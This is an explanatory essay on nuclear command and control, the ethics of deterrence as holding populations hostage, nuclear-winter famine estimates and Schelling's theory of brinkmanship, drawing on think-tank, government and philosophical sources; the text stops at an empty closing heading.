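# Nuclear command and control, artificial intelligence and the world as hostage

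## How nuclear weapons are commanded

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. No state has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Governments keep these weapons mainly for deterrence, which means preventing an action by threatening to punish it. For the threat to be credible, a government must be able to learn that it is under attack, decide how to respond and get an order to crews in submarines, missile silos and air bases, perhaps while warheads are landing. The people, procedures, sensors and communication links that make this possible are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3.

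Governments publish little about NC3, and most of what is public concerns the American system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate that the system has 250 components on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office expects maintaining and modernizing it to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

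### The five functions

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, gave NC3 five functions. Hays sets them out in *On the Precipice* (2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists.

The first step is to watch for an attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of missile engines, and large ground radars track objects in flight. The American system draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, before it passes an assessment to the president and the commanders. This is called "dual phenomenology". Single sources have raised false alarms before, and whatever causes a false alarm in a heat sensor will probably not cause one in a radar at the same time.

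Most planning happens in peacetime. US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of the nuclear forces, keeps a set of prepared strike options. Its planners can adapt them during a crisis, for instance into a limited strike or one aimed only at the other side's weapons. A president under attack therefore chooses from existing options, so nobody has to write a war plan in ten minutes.

To decide whether to use nuclear weapons, the president confers over secure lines with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command. The Pentagon's command center sends any resulting order as a short encrypted text, called an emergency action message, over several radio and satellite routes at once. American missile submarines can receive it underwater because very low frequency radio penetrates seawater.

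The last function is managing the forces, which continues after the first launch because somebody has to know which submarines and bombers survive and what they can still do. Under the Pentagon's definition, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, NC3 exists to ensure the authorized "employment and/or termination" of nuclear operations, so someone must also still be able to halt them. Narrow AI tools already help with monitoring, detection and maintenance, as Mishra and Reiner describe in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), but most nuclear-armed states still require a human to authorize use.

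### From a warning to a launch order

Satellites register the heat of an intercontinental ballistic missile's engines soon after it leaves its silo. According to the US Defense Department, China's new warning satellites can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command center within three to four minutes. *World nuclear forces* (2026), Kristensen and Korda's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites these figures.

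In the American procedure, as Hays describes it, an initial conference assesses the warning data. If the evidence grows stronger, a missile attack conference follows, scripted to cover what participants must tell one another, verify and record. A military aide who accompanies the president carries a black briefcase, the "football", which holds war plans and secure communication devices. The president proves his identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit" and selects an option. A final conference oversees the sending of the order. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act before anything launches. After launch, commanders can recall a bomber but cannot recall or disable an intercontinental missile.

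Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental missile attack at 15 to 30 minutes. Governments do not publish how that time is divided among the steps of a response, so any breakdown is guesswork. If the warning time is counted from launch, and American satellites give warning about as quickly as Chinese ones reportedly do, between 11 and 27 minutes remain to confirm the attack, confer, decide, send the order and fire, and the president gets only part of that.

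A submarine can fire from much closer to its target. Hays puts the time available then at "only minutes", but the steps are the same. On the Chinese figures, the alert alone takes three or four minutes, so there may not be time to finish the conferences. A government that wants to be sure it can retaliate therefore cannot count on doing so before the attack lands.

### Second strikes and launch on warning

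A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them. If such an attack could succeed, the threat of retaliation would not deter it. States therefore build a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate. They usually rely on submarines because an attacker cannot find them to destroy them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 1,895 of the roughly 3,700 warheads in the usable American stockpile, a little over half, are assigned to submarine missiles.

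Missile silos cannot be hidden, so an attacker can target them. Under a policy called launch on warning, a government that expects to lose its silo missiles can launch them when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. The attacker then hits empty silos and gains nothing by striking first. But the government is relying on its sensors, and if they are wrong, it has started a nuclear war with missiles it cannot recall.

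If submarines alone can inflict damage that no attacker would accept, silo missiles add little to deterrence, and a president loses little by waiting to see whether a warning of attack is true. A government less sure that enough of its forces would survive has more reason to launch quickly. The United States is deliberately vague about what it would do. Its options include launching on a confirmed warning, launching after the first detonations and riding out the whole attack. Hays writes that American plans contain elements of all three, so that an adversary cannot plan a surprise attack around any one of them.

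China seems to be moving toward the faster option. For decades it stored warheads apart from missiles, which ruled out a launch within minutes. According to Pentagon assessments cited by Kristensen and Korda, China has been working on an "early warning counterstrike" posture since 2022; it has at least three warning satellites in orbit and has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. Kristensen and Korda add that there is no public evidence that those missiles carry nuclear warheads, and that Beijing reaffirmed its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first in November 2025. Launching on warning is compatible with that pledge if an attack is really under way, but a launch on a false warning would be a first use.

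### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and they must never work otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never problem. In American doctrine, the first requirement is called positive control and the second negative control. The two conflict because nearly anything that makes an unauthorized launch harder also adds a step between a legitimate order and its execution.

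On the "never" side, most American weapons carry permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming the weapon without a code. Hays describes them as the last technical safeguard, separate from the decision to launch, and notes that their designers meant them to slow things down. The rules also ensure that no single operator has enough information to complete the critical steps, and they require a second person to confirm and act independently.

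To meet the "always" requirement, a command system must work even if an attack kills the leader or cuts every line to the forces. One safeguard is a backup headquarters. The United States keeps the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, as a command center for the president and defense secretary in case an attack destroys the ones on the ground. It also keeps E-6B aircraft to relay orders to submarines.

Delegation is another, more troubling remedy. In June 1950, two days after the Korean War began, General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, secretly agreed with the general who held the bombs that LeMay's command could take them if a nuclear attack cut contact with the president. He later explained that after a bomb on Washington, nobody might know who or where the president was. That is a serious argument for "always", but the agreement also meant that two generals had privately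 decided when civilian control would lapse.

Each British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of the submarines that carry the country's Trident missiles, with instructions to follow if all communications are lost. The captain would then carry out a decision that the prime minister made in advance, perhaps in the first days of office, with no knowledge of the war in question. An enemy who destroyed London would still not know what the letters order. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a system for getting a launch order to the missiles even if an attack had killed the leadership.

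### Who may give the order

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president can seek advice but does not need the advisers' agreement, and they "are then required to transmit and implement the orders", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces. Experts disagree about the source of this "sole authority". The Congressional Research Service treats it as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, which a National Security Council paper, NSC-30, first put in writing in 1948. The disagreement matters for proposals to require a second person's approval, because Congress can change a tradition more easily than a constitutional power.

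Sole authority is partly a "never" rule. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations counts it among the measures against rogue commanders and against mistakes in silos, submarines and bombers, though it doesn't restrain the president. She also writes that deterrence depends on the military retaliating as soon as the president gives a legal order. In principle, an officer therefore has some grounds to refuse an unlawful order, but an officer with a few minutes and a valid code would struggle to argue that the order is unlawful.

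Russia appears to spread the decision a little wider. Its counterpart to the football is the Cheget, a briefcase that came into service in 1985. The president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each hold one of the three briefcases, which connect them while they decide. The General Staff then passes authorization codes to the forces. Two of the three men may have to agree before a launch, though outsiders are not certain of this. Even then, the rule would restrain a president only if a minister or general he had appointed was willing to hold out against him.

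In Britain the prime minister decides, in person or through the letters of last resort. Much less is public about China. Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, but outsiders cannot say with confidence how it would reach a nuclear decision or whether Xi could act alone. China's declared policy covers when it would use nuclear weapons but not who would give the order.

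### Arsenals after New START

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. They count a warhead as "deployed" if it is on a missile or at a base with operational forces.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total with retired warheads |
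|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The minutes between warning and order matter most for these weapons. All the figures are estimates, and some are uncertain. The count of 34 Chinese warheads rests partly on what US officials have said privately, and the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 in March 2026, about 200 more than SIPRI's estimate. The world total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads, while usable stockpiles grew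 by about 130 warheads in a year.

The New START treaty limited the two largest arsenals, those of the United States and Russia, from 2011 until February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. SIPRI's higher deployed totals do not by themselves show a breach, because they include weapons at bomber bases, where the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, and shorter-range American bombs in Europe, which the treaty left out. However, in its report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US government judged that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of that year.

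New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its central limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but Washington never formally replied, as Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Moscow would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. Either side can now abandon the limits at any time, and outsiders find it harder to check compliance because the treaty's declarations were their source of official data on deployments.

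The United States wants a new treaty that also covers Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing force. China answers that the two larger powers must cut first. Trump, Putin and Xi discussed the matter in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the first summit of the three countries' leaders, but announced no new limits. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism and that the White House promised talks on reducing nuclear risks.

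## What it means to hold populations hostage

Most of the people a nuclear war would kill have no part in the decision to start one. A deterrent threat works because the weapons can reach those people, and strategists and philosophers have called them hostages since about 1960. How well the word fits depends on which people it describes.

A hostage-holder threatens to harm a captive unless a third party meets a demand. A robber who points a gun at a cashier to keep the police outside has taken a hostage. If he points the gun at the police instead, he is directly threatening the people whose conduct he wants to control, so they are not hostages.

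An adversary's population fits this definition. The American government warns Russia's leaders that if they launch a nuclear attack, a great many Russians will die. The demand is made of the leaders, but most of the people who would be killed if they refused are civilians such as bus drivers, nurses and children. Russia holds Americans hostage in the same way.

The word "hostage" doesn't fit people in countries outside a nuclear conflict well. A large war might starve people in Nigeria or Brazil, but nobody is threatening them to get something from their governments. They are bystanders, which in a way makes their complaint stronger. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin points out in *Nuclear Intentions* that even someone who thinks every citizen of an aggressor nation shares its leaders' guilt would have to count citizens of other countries as noncombatants.

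The governments that own the weapons are hostages only in a loose sense, since no one is holding them captive. Each keeps its arsenal because giving it up while a rival kept one would expose it to blackmail or attack.

### From Schelling to Iklé

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling saw the balance of terror as a huge modern version of the exchange of hostages, in which rulers sealed treaties by sending relatives to live at each other's courts. He concluded that a weapon that can destroy the other side's missiles gives its owner a reason to strike first, while one that can only kill civilians does not. By the same reasoning, a country that shields its own people may make war more likely, much as a king who got his children back would be freer to break the treaty.

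In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished between taking something by brute force and using the power to hurt, which works only while its holder keeps the harm in reserve. Armies had usually needed to win a war before they could harm the enemy's civilians at will, but nuclear missiles made it possible to do so without winning first.

Fred Iklé, a defense analyst who soon afterwards ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, accepted much of this description and was appalled by it. His essay "Can Nuclear Deterrence Last Out the Century?" appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1973, and Michael Krepon quotes its main passages in Arms Control Wonk's *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?* (2011). Iklé wrote that the method for preventing war rested on a practice condemned since the Dark Ages, "the mass killing of hostages." He thought jargon such as "assured destruction" hid this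 by leaving out what the weapons would destroy. He also doubted that the method would last, because nobody could rule out an accident or an unauthorized launch, and Winston Churchill had admitted in 1955 that deterrence did not cover lunatics, or a dictator in the mood of Hitler in his last bunker.

Iklé wanted missile defenses, precise "smart" weapons and an end to options for prompt nuclear retaliation, because haste leaves no time to catch a mistake. Krepon notes that arms controllers tend to agree with Iklé's diagnosis but object to the missile defenses. Schelling's reasoning supports their objection, since a defense that worked for only one side would protect that side's population while leaving the other side's hostage.

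The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky replied in the same journal that October, in "The Mutual Hostage Relationship Between America and Russia." He argued that the vulnerability came from the weapons themselves and that no change of doctrine would end it. According to a 1974 article in the Congressional Record, the two essays helped stimulate a new debate about American nuclear forces. The disagreement still matters because governments can hardly be blamed for the vulnerability, or asked to end it, if it is a physical fact rather than a policy. Panofsky was right that cities cannot be hidden from missiles, but governments still choose whether to target them and how fast they are prepared to fire.

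### Babies on bumpers

The best-known moral objection comes from the Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey. He imagined a Labor Day weekend when nobody died on American roads because every driver had found a baby tied to his front bumper. Ramsey thought this would be no way to regulate traffic even if it worked perfectly, because it uses innocent lives as a mere means of restraining someone else. The case has all four parts of hostage-holding, since whoever tied on the babies demands careful driving and a crash kills the baby.

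The political philosopher Michael Walzer thought the example misleading in two ways. Ramsey's babies are bound and terrified, but deterrence neither injures nor confines the people it threatens, who go to work, raise families and rarely think about missiles. Also, nobody in Ramsey's story means to kill a baby, while deterrence depends on thousands of trained people who stand ready to kill on purpose. Walzer preferred to compare deterrence to a state that prevents murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends.

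Walzer is right that the hostages live normally, but they are still hostages. A captor confines people to keep them within reach, and a missile that can cross an ocean makes confinement unnecessary. His reply does change the objection to holding them hostage. If they suffer nothing now, deterrence only imposes a risk of death on them, and how serious that is depends largely on the size of the risk. If the risk were zero, the only remaining objection would be to the holder's intention.

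Ramsey held that if an act is wrong, sincerely threatening it is wrong too. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka considers cases where this rule gives a strange result because only a sincere intention to retaliate will prevent an attack. The defender forms the intention, the attack never comes and nobody gets hurt. It seems odd to condemn the defender for that, although carrying out the retaliation would be monstrous. Kavka grants that a bluff would usually work instead. But strategists often insist that nuclear deterrence needs real intent, and if they are right, the puzzle applies to actual nuclear policy.

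Ramsey's solution was to aim only at military targets and rely on the fear of unavoidable civilian deaths nearby to deter the enemy. Walzer objected that if those deaths were few they would not deter, and if the strategy needed them, its planners could hardly disclaim responsibility for them. His objection seems correct, because civilians remain hostages as long as their deaths are meant to influence the enemy, even if the weapons are aimed elsewhere. Walzer also thought it would not help to hand the decision to a computer that fired automatically after an attack, because the people who designed the program and ordered its use would have planned the killing.

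Yet Walzer did not call for disarmament. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* describes him as reluctantly approving deterrence in *Just and Unjust Wars*, his book on the morality of war, even though deterrence rests on a threat to destroy millions of noncombatants. Walzer saw no other protection for a country facing a nuclear-armed enemy, and nuclear war was so great an evil that threatening it seemed defensible to him if the threat prevented the war.

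### Whether the threat keeps the peace

The philosopher Steven Lee's article "The Morality of Nuclear Deterrence: Hostage-Holding and Consequences," published in *Ethics* in April 1985, addressed two separate questions, as its title suggests: what deterrence does to its hostages and what it achieves. The argument that deterrence works rests mostly on the fact that the great powers have not fought a third world war.

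In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, the political scientist Joseph Nye writes that deterrence has contributed to the longest period without war among great powers since the modern state developed. Eighty-one years have passed since 1945, compared with 21 between the two world wars. It is plausible that deterrence helped, because a leader in 1914 could imagine a short and profitable war, which is much harder when the other side has missile submarines.

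The record supports little more than the word "contributed." There has been only one such period, and the memory of the Second World War, American alliances and growing trade may also have helped cause it. The count also depends on definitions. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, when only the United States had the bomb. Soviet and Chinese forces clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, when both sides had nuclear weapons in each case. Both of these conflicts stayed small, which a defender of deterrence can fairly count in its favor.

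Luck may account for some of the peace. *The Nuclear Seduction*, a study of Cold War crises, reports that American, Soviet and other leaders admitted that on many occasions their actions in Third World conflicts could have led to nuclear use. They took these risks for political goals. Deterrence probably made them more careful, but nobody can say how many wars it prevented. Its benefit also has to be weighed against a disaster that has not happened yet.

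### The argument in three premises

The idea that the whole world is a hostage can be set out as an argument:

1. Nuclear use would devastate people who have no say in it.
2. Keeping the threat ready leaves a continuing chance of use.
3. No state can remove that chance alone.

If all three claims are true, the world bears a risk that it did not accept and cannot escape. Someone could agree with every step of this argument and still think that the peace is worth the risk.

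"Did not accept" fairly describes most governments, if not every citizen. Voters in nuclear-armed democracies have some influence over policy. Most other countries have no influence, and many have objected formally. Nye counts 91 states, none of them nuclear-armed, that signed a treaty to ban nuclear weapons. The second premise depends on the record of false alarms and other near misses. The first and third can be tested against climate research and the cases of two countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

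### What a war would do to bystanders

Burning cities produce soot. If enough of it rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, sunlight heats it and lifts it further. It then spreads around the world and dims the sun for years. Researchers in the early 1980s named the resulting cold "nuclear winter."

In 2022 Lili Xia and nine colleagues published estimates of the famine that would follow a nuclear war. They ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, fed the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight into models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people each country could still feed. Four of their scenarios show the range of results.

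| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on urban targets | Deaths from the blasts | People without food at the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last describes a war between the United States and Russia that also includes attacks on China, Japan and several European countries. In that war, world calorie production from the main crops falls by about 90 percent within four years.

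Even a regional nuclear war would badly harm countries that took no part in it. If a war between India and Pakistan produced 27 million tonnes of soot, the calories that China, Russia, the United States, France, Britain and North Korea get from major crops and sea fish would fall by between 30 and 86 percent. India and Pakistan would suffer terribly from the bombs, but their calories from these sources would fall by less than 10 percent because they lie further south.

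These numbers depend on what the survivors do. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food, and that each feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 calories a day while the rest get nothing. In their most generous case, people eat all the crops now fed to animals, waste nothing at home and share food equally across the world, and everyone has enough to eat even after the 47-million-tonne war. That case is hard to imagine after a nuclear war. The model leaves out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, which would make things worse, and most of the ways farmers might adapt, which would help.

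The wars in the lower rows are also very large. Kristensen and Korda estimate that India and Pakistan have about 360 warheads between them, not 500, and the 4,400 weapons in the last row exceed the roughly 4,000 now deployed by all nine nuclear-armed states. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, proposes 2,000 warheads for its largest scenario and assumes that each side would use about half its stockpile.

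The main dispute is over how much soot would get high enough. Most global studies assume an amount and a height, as *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) notes. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), which covers sunburn and skin cancer, still starts from 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. For *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, tried to calculate the amount and height by modeling the fireball and the spread of the fire, and then modeled the global climate. They found a much smaller climate effect from a war between India and Pakistan than a university-led group had found in 2014. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the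 kind of fire each group expected. A firestorm, which draws air inward and sends up a tall column, lifts smoke much higher than a fire that the wind pushes along the ground.

Critics including Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, said that the Los Alamos team had put too little fuel in its simulated city, made the wind too strong, stopped the simulation too early and left out the heat released as clouds form, which would push smoke higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the team reported new runs with a range of fuel loads and said that its winds were weak enough for a firestorm. It agreed that the modeling of clouds needed more work.

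Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that since the 1980s, university and civilian scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in keeping a nuclear first strike credible, which severe cooling would undermine because the attacker would starve too. That interest is a good reason to check the laboratories' assumptions, but it is not evidence about how much of a modern city would burn.

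Recent wildfires provide a limited test of the models. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere and circled the world, as the models predict. But those fires burned forests rather than cities, and they sent up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest war in the table.

The National Academies' committee did no modeling of its own, left out radioactive fallout and did not take sides. It considers climate simulation fairly robust, and fires and their emissions among the least certain parts of the analysis. It says the uncertainties compound at each step, so nobody can precisely predict the outcome of a particular war. Ross expects a United Nations panel to report in 2027.

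The first premise still holds for the populations under attack, since tens or hundreds of millions of people would die even without any soot. Whether it holds for bystanders depends on the war. If Los Alamos is right about India and Pakistan, a small exchange between them might not cause famine in most of the world. For a war between the United States and Russia, the soot estimates would have to be too high by far more than a factor of ten for bystanders to be spared. If only a tenth of the assumed 150 million tonnes reached the stratosphere, the amount would still be close to the 16-million-tonne case, in which more than 900 million people go without food.

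### Whether a state can leave

South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given up all of them. It built six bombs in secret, and around 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the program in 1993.

South Africa could dismantle its six bombs because no rival's arsenal forced it to keep them. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending and none of its neighbors had the bomb. South Africans are still bystanders, though. Xia and colleagues estimate that a halt in food trade after a distant nuclear war would hit African countries severely, and South Africa could not change that by keeping its bombs or dismantling them.

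The third premise therefore needs a narrower reading. A state can remove its own weapons, and one with a large arsenal can reduce the danger to everybody else by acting alone. The United States and Russia together own about 86 percent of the world's warheads, so either could make the worst possible war much smaller. Either could also follow Iklé's advice and give up its options for prompt launch. But no state can bring the chance of nuclear war to zero by itself, because eight others would still be armed. The more a government fears one of those eight, the riskier disarmament seems.

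Governments now cite the case of Ukraine. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, the third-largest such force in the world. Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia, and in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

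The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. The signatories promised to consult one another if questions arose about the commitments, and to go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons.

Keeping the warheads would not necessarily have made Ukraine safe, because it could not have fired them in 1994. It would have needed to take control of them and then maintain them, against the wishes of both Moscow and Washington, while its economy was collapsing. Nobody knows whether it would have succeeded or whether Russia would have attacked sooner to stop it. It is safer to conclude that Ukraine gave up weapons it did not control and had no way to enforce the promises it received in return. Any government thinking about disarming alone will have noticed that Russia later attacked Ukraine.

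## When nuclear threats change what an opponent does

A government that carries out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed state risks its own destruction. Once a threat has failed to stop an opponent, the government that made it therefore has a strong reason not to carry it out. The opponent knows this and so has a reason not to believe the threat, which is called the credibility problem. If Soviet troops had seized West Berlin during the Cold War, for example, an American president could have ordered a nuclear strike. He would then probably have lost New York and Washington, and he still would not have had Berlin.

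A threat of nuclear retaliation is most credible when the country making it has the most at stake. A country that has just lost its cities gains little by holding back, so an attacker has to take its threat seriously. It is much harder to believe that a government would accept losing its cities over an ally's territory or a disputed border.

One remedy is to give up some of the freedom to back down. Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes the American troops in Europe as a "trip wire" that would bring the United States into a European war whether or not the Soviets thought it wanted to fight. The trip wire only ensured that Americans would be fighting, and a president would still have had to choose whether to use nuclear weapons. A system that retaliates automatically would remove that choice as well.

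### Deterrence and compellence

Compellence, unlike deterrence, means using a threat to make an opponent do something, or stop something already under way. Nuclear coercion covers both.

Most theorists think compellence is harder than deterrence, mainly because the side making the threat has to start the clash if its opponent doesn't comply. A driver who parks across a road deters others from using it, since they would have to cause the collision. A driver who wants the parked car moved has to threaten to ram it, and would cause the collision himself. A deterrent threat can also stand for decades without a deadline, as *Credible Commitments* points out, but a compellent demand needs one, or the opponent can stall indefinitely. Giving in to compellence is also more humiliating. A government that has been deterred can claim that it never meant to attack, but one that has been compelled must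 visibly withdraw its troops or missiles, and it may worry about the next demand.

A government can try to shift the burden of acting first onto its opponent. In the Berlin crises of 1958 and 1961, the Soviet Union tried to compel Western forces to leave the city, but they stayed. In its statements, Moscow threatened only to retaliate if the West used nuclear weapons first. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, still count both crises as nuclear compellence, because Moscow backed its demand by testing nuclear weapons and, in 1958, stationing nuclear missiles in East Germany.

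### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's main answer to the credibility problem was that a government can threaten a risk of war instead of war itself. He imagined a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver cannot convincingly threaten to kill them both, but he can press the accelerator to the floor. Every second at high speed brings some chance of a fatal crash, and the hitchhiker can end the danger by throwing the gun out of the window. The tactic works only if some speeds are dangerous but not certain to kill. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have no credible threat.

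Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Between states, the chance comes from false alarms, panic, broken communications, officers who exceed their orders and governments that misread each other. All of these become more likely when forces are on alert. To raise the risk, a government has to do something that makes the situation harder to control, such as putting bombers on alert, sending troops into a disputed area or fighting a limited war. Announcing that the risk has gone from 2 to 7 percent is not enough. Schelling defined brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war," one that its creator does not fully control.

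Such a threat can work when a threat of deliberate war would not. Suppose two governments both claim an island. The first values it at 5 points and the second at 10, and each would lose 100 points in a nuclear war. A government that yields loses only its chance of getting the island.

If the crisis carries a 3 percent risk of war, holding out costs each government an average of 3 points, which is less than the island is worth to either of them. At 7 percent, the first government is paying 7 points for something worth 5, while the second is paying 7 for something worth 10. The first can tolerate a risk of up to 5 percent and the second up to 10 percent, so the first should yield. If both know all the numbers, it should yield at once, before anyone has run any risk. (This treats the island as won even if war comes. If war destroys the prize as well, the limits fall to about 4.8 and 9.1 percent.)

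The second government wins even though it is unwilling to start a war on purpose, since it would lose 100 points to gain 10. A threat of risk can therefore be credible when a threat of deliberate war is not. It also leaves some room for error. Schelling notes that if a government threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war and the opponent goes ahead anyway, the odds are still nineteen to one that no war follows. If the government had threatened certain war, it would have to start one or lose its credibility.

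### When the estimates are wrong

Nobody in a real crisis knows the numbers. Suppose the first government wrongly thinks the island is worth only 3 points to its rival. It waits, expecting the rival to quit once the risk passes 3 percent. The rival does not quit, and the first government gives up only as the risk reaches 5 percent. The rival gets the island, as before, but both governments have run a nearly 5 percent risk of nuclear war. If they value the island almost equally and each underestimates the other, the risk can climb toward 10 percent before either yields.

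Misjudging the risk can be worse. If both sides believe the risk of war is 4 percent and it is really 20, each is accepting an expected loss of 20 points for an island worth 5 or 10, and both should have left. They may never find out, since four out of five such crises would end without a war. Schelling compares this to surviving one round of Russian roulette, which is no reason to think the game is safe. Governments still seem to take comfort from surviving such crises. According to *Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), an essay from the Estonian think tank ICDS, Russia's vague threats over Ukraine lost force as Moscow repeated them without acting.

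Risk also builds up over time. If a crisis carries a 1 percent risk each week, the total is almost 10 percent after ten weeks and about 18 percent after twenty. A government that expects its rival to give way within days will weigh only the coming week's risk, an expected loss of 1 point, against a prize worth 5. It will reach the same conclusion in week twenty as in week one. Two governments that reason this way can end up running a total risk that neither would have accepted at the start.

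The 100 points also include only what each government minds losing, so bystanders who would starve after the war do not count unless the governments care about them. Brinkmanship still puts those bystanders' lives at stake. In one of Schelling's examples, a European country fires randomly exploding nuclear missiles over Russia to force it out of Hungary, and he mentions in parentheses that "the rest of the world" shares the risk.

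Leaders may not calculate this way. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, agrees with Schelling that nuclear strategy manipulates risk, but thinks it works more through fear of a horrifying war than through estimates of the war's probability and consequences. If he is right, a threat may work on a frightened government even when the danger is small, which gives leaders a reason to exaggerate the danger.

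### Ladders and accidents

In *On Escalation* (1965), the American strategist Herman Kahn described a more orderly process, a ladder of 44 rungs from an "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to "spasm or insensate war" at the top, where both sides fire everything they have. He put the main threshold for using nuclear weapons about halfway up. The ladder therefore includes many kinds of nuclear war short of the worst, and a government can in principle climb one rung, wait for a response and bargain. Strategists say that a side has "escalation dominance" if it can do better than its opponent on the next rung, since it can then dare the opponent to climb.

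Kahn's ladder is a useful list of choices that leaders might otherwise overlook, but it can guide bargaining only if both sides recognize roughly the same rungs. A government might intend a single nuclear explosion as a warning, and its opponent might mistake it for the start of a general attack. Schelling preferred the image of a curved slope that gets steeper toward the edge, where nobody can be sure which step will make them slip.

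Inadvertent escalation occurs when someone's action raises the level of conflict in a way they did not expect or intend. It can happen even if everyone obeys orders. Suppose one side bombs a radar that guides air defenses and also watches for nuclear missiles. The attacker thinks it has made its aircraft safer, but the defender has lost part of its warning system and may conclude that a first strike is coming. Downes and Glaser list this among the ways conventional fighting could lead to nuclear use, along with accidents and loss of control over shorter-range nuclear weapons deployed among ordinary forces. They add that such cases remain hypothetical.

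The same uncertainty affects small wars. A nuclear balance that prevents large wars may encourage smaller ones, because each side expects the other to avoid escalation. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, and the usual example is the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil. Perkovich finds that no authoritative leader on either side made a credible threat to use nuclear weapons then or in the five violent crises that followed. That fits the paradox, though the two countries had fought repeatedly before either had a usable bomb.

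The paradox is in tension with Schelling's argument. Leaders who are confident that a small war will stay small have less reason to avoid one, but the threat that leaves something to chance works only if they doubt this. Both effects can occur together, because leaders may start a small war thinking they can control it, and the fighting may then create the risk of escalation they had discounted.

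### The nuclear taboo

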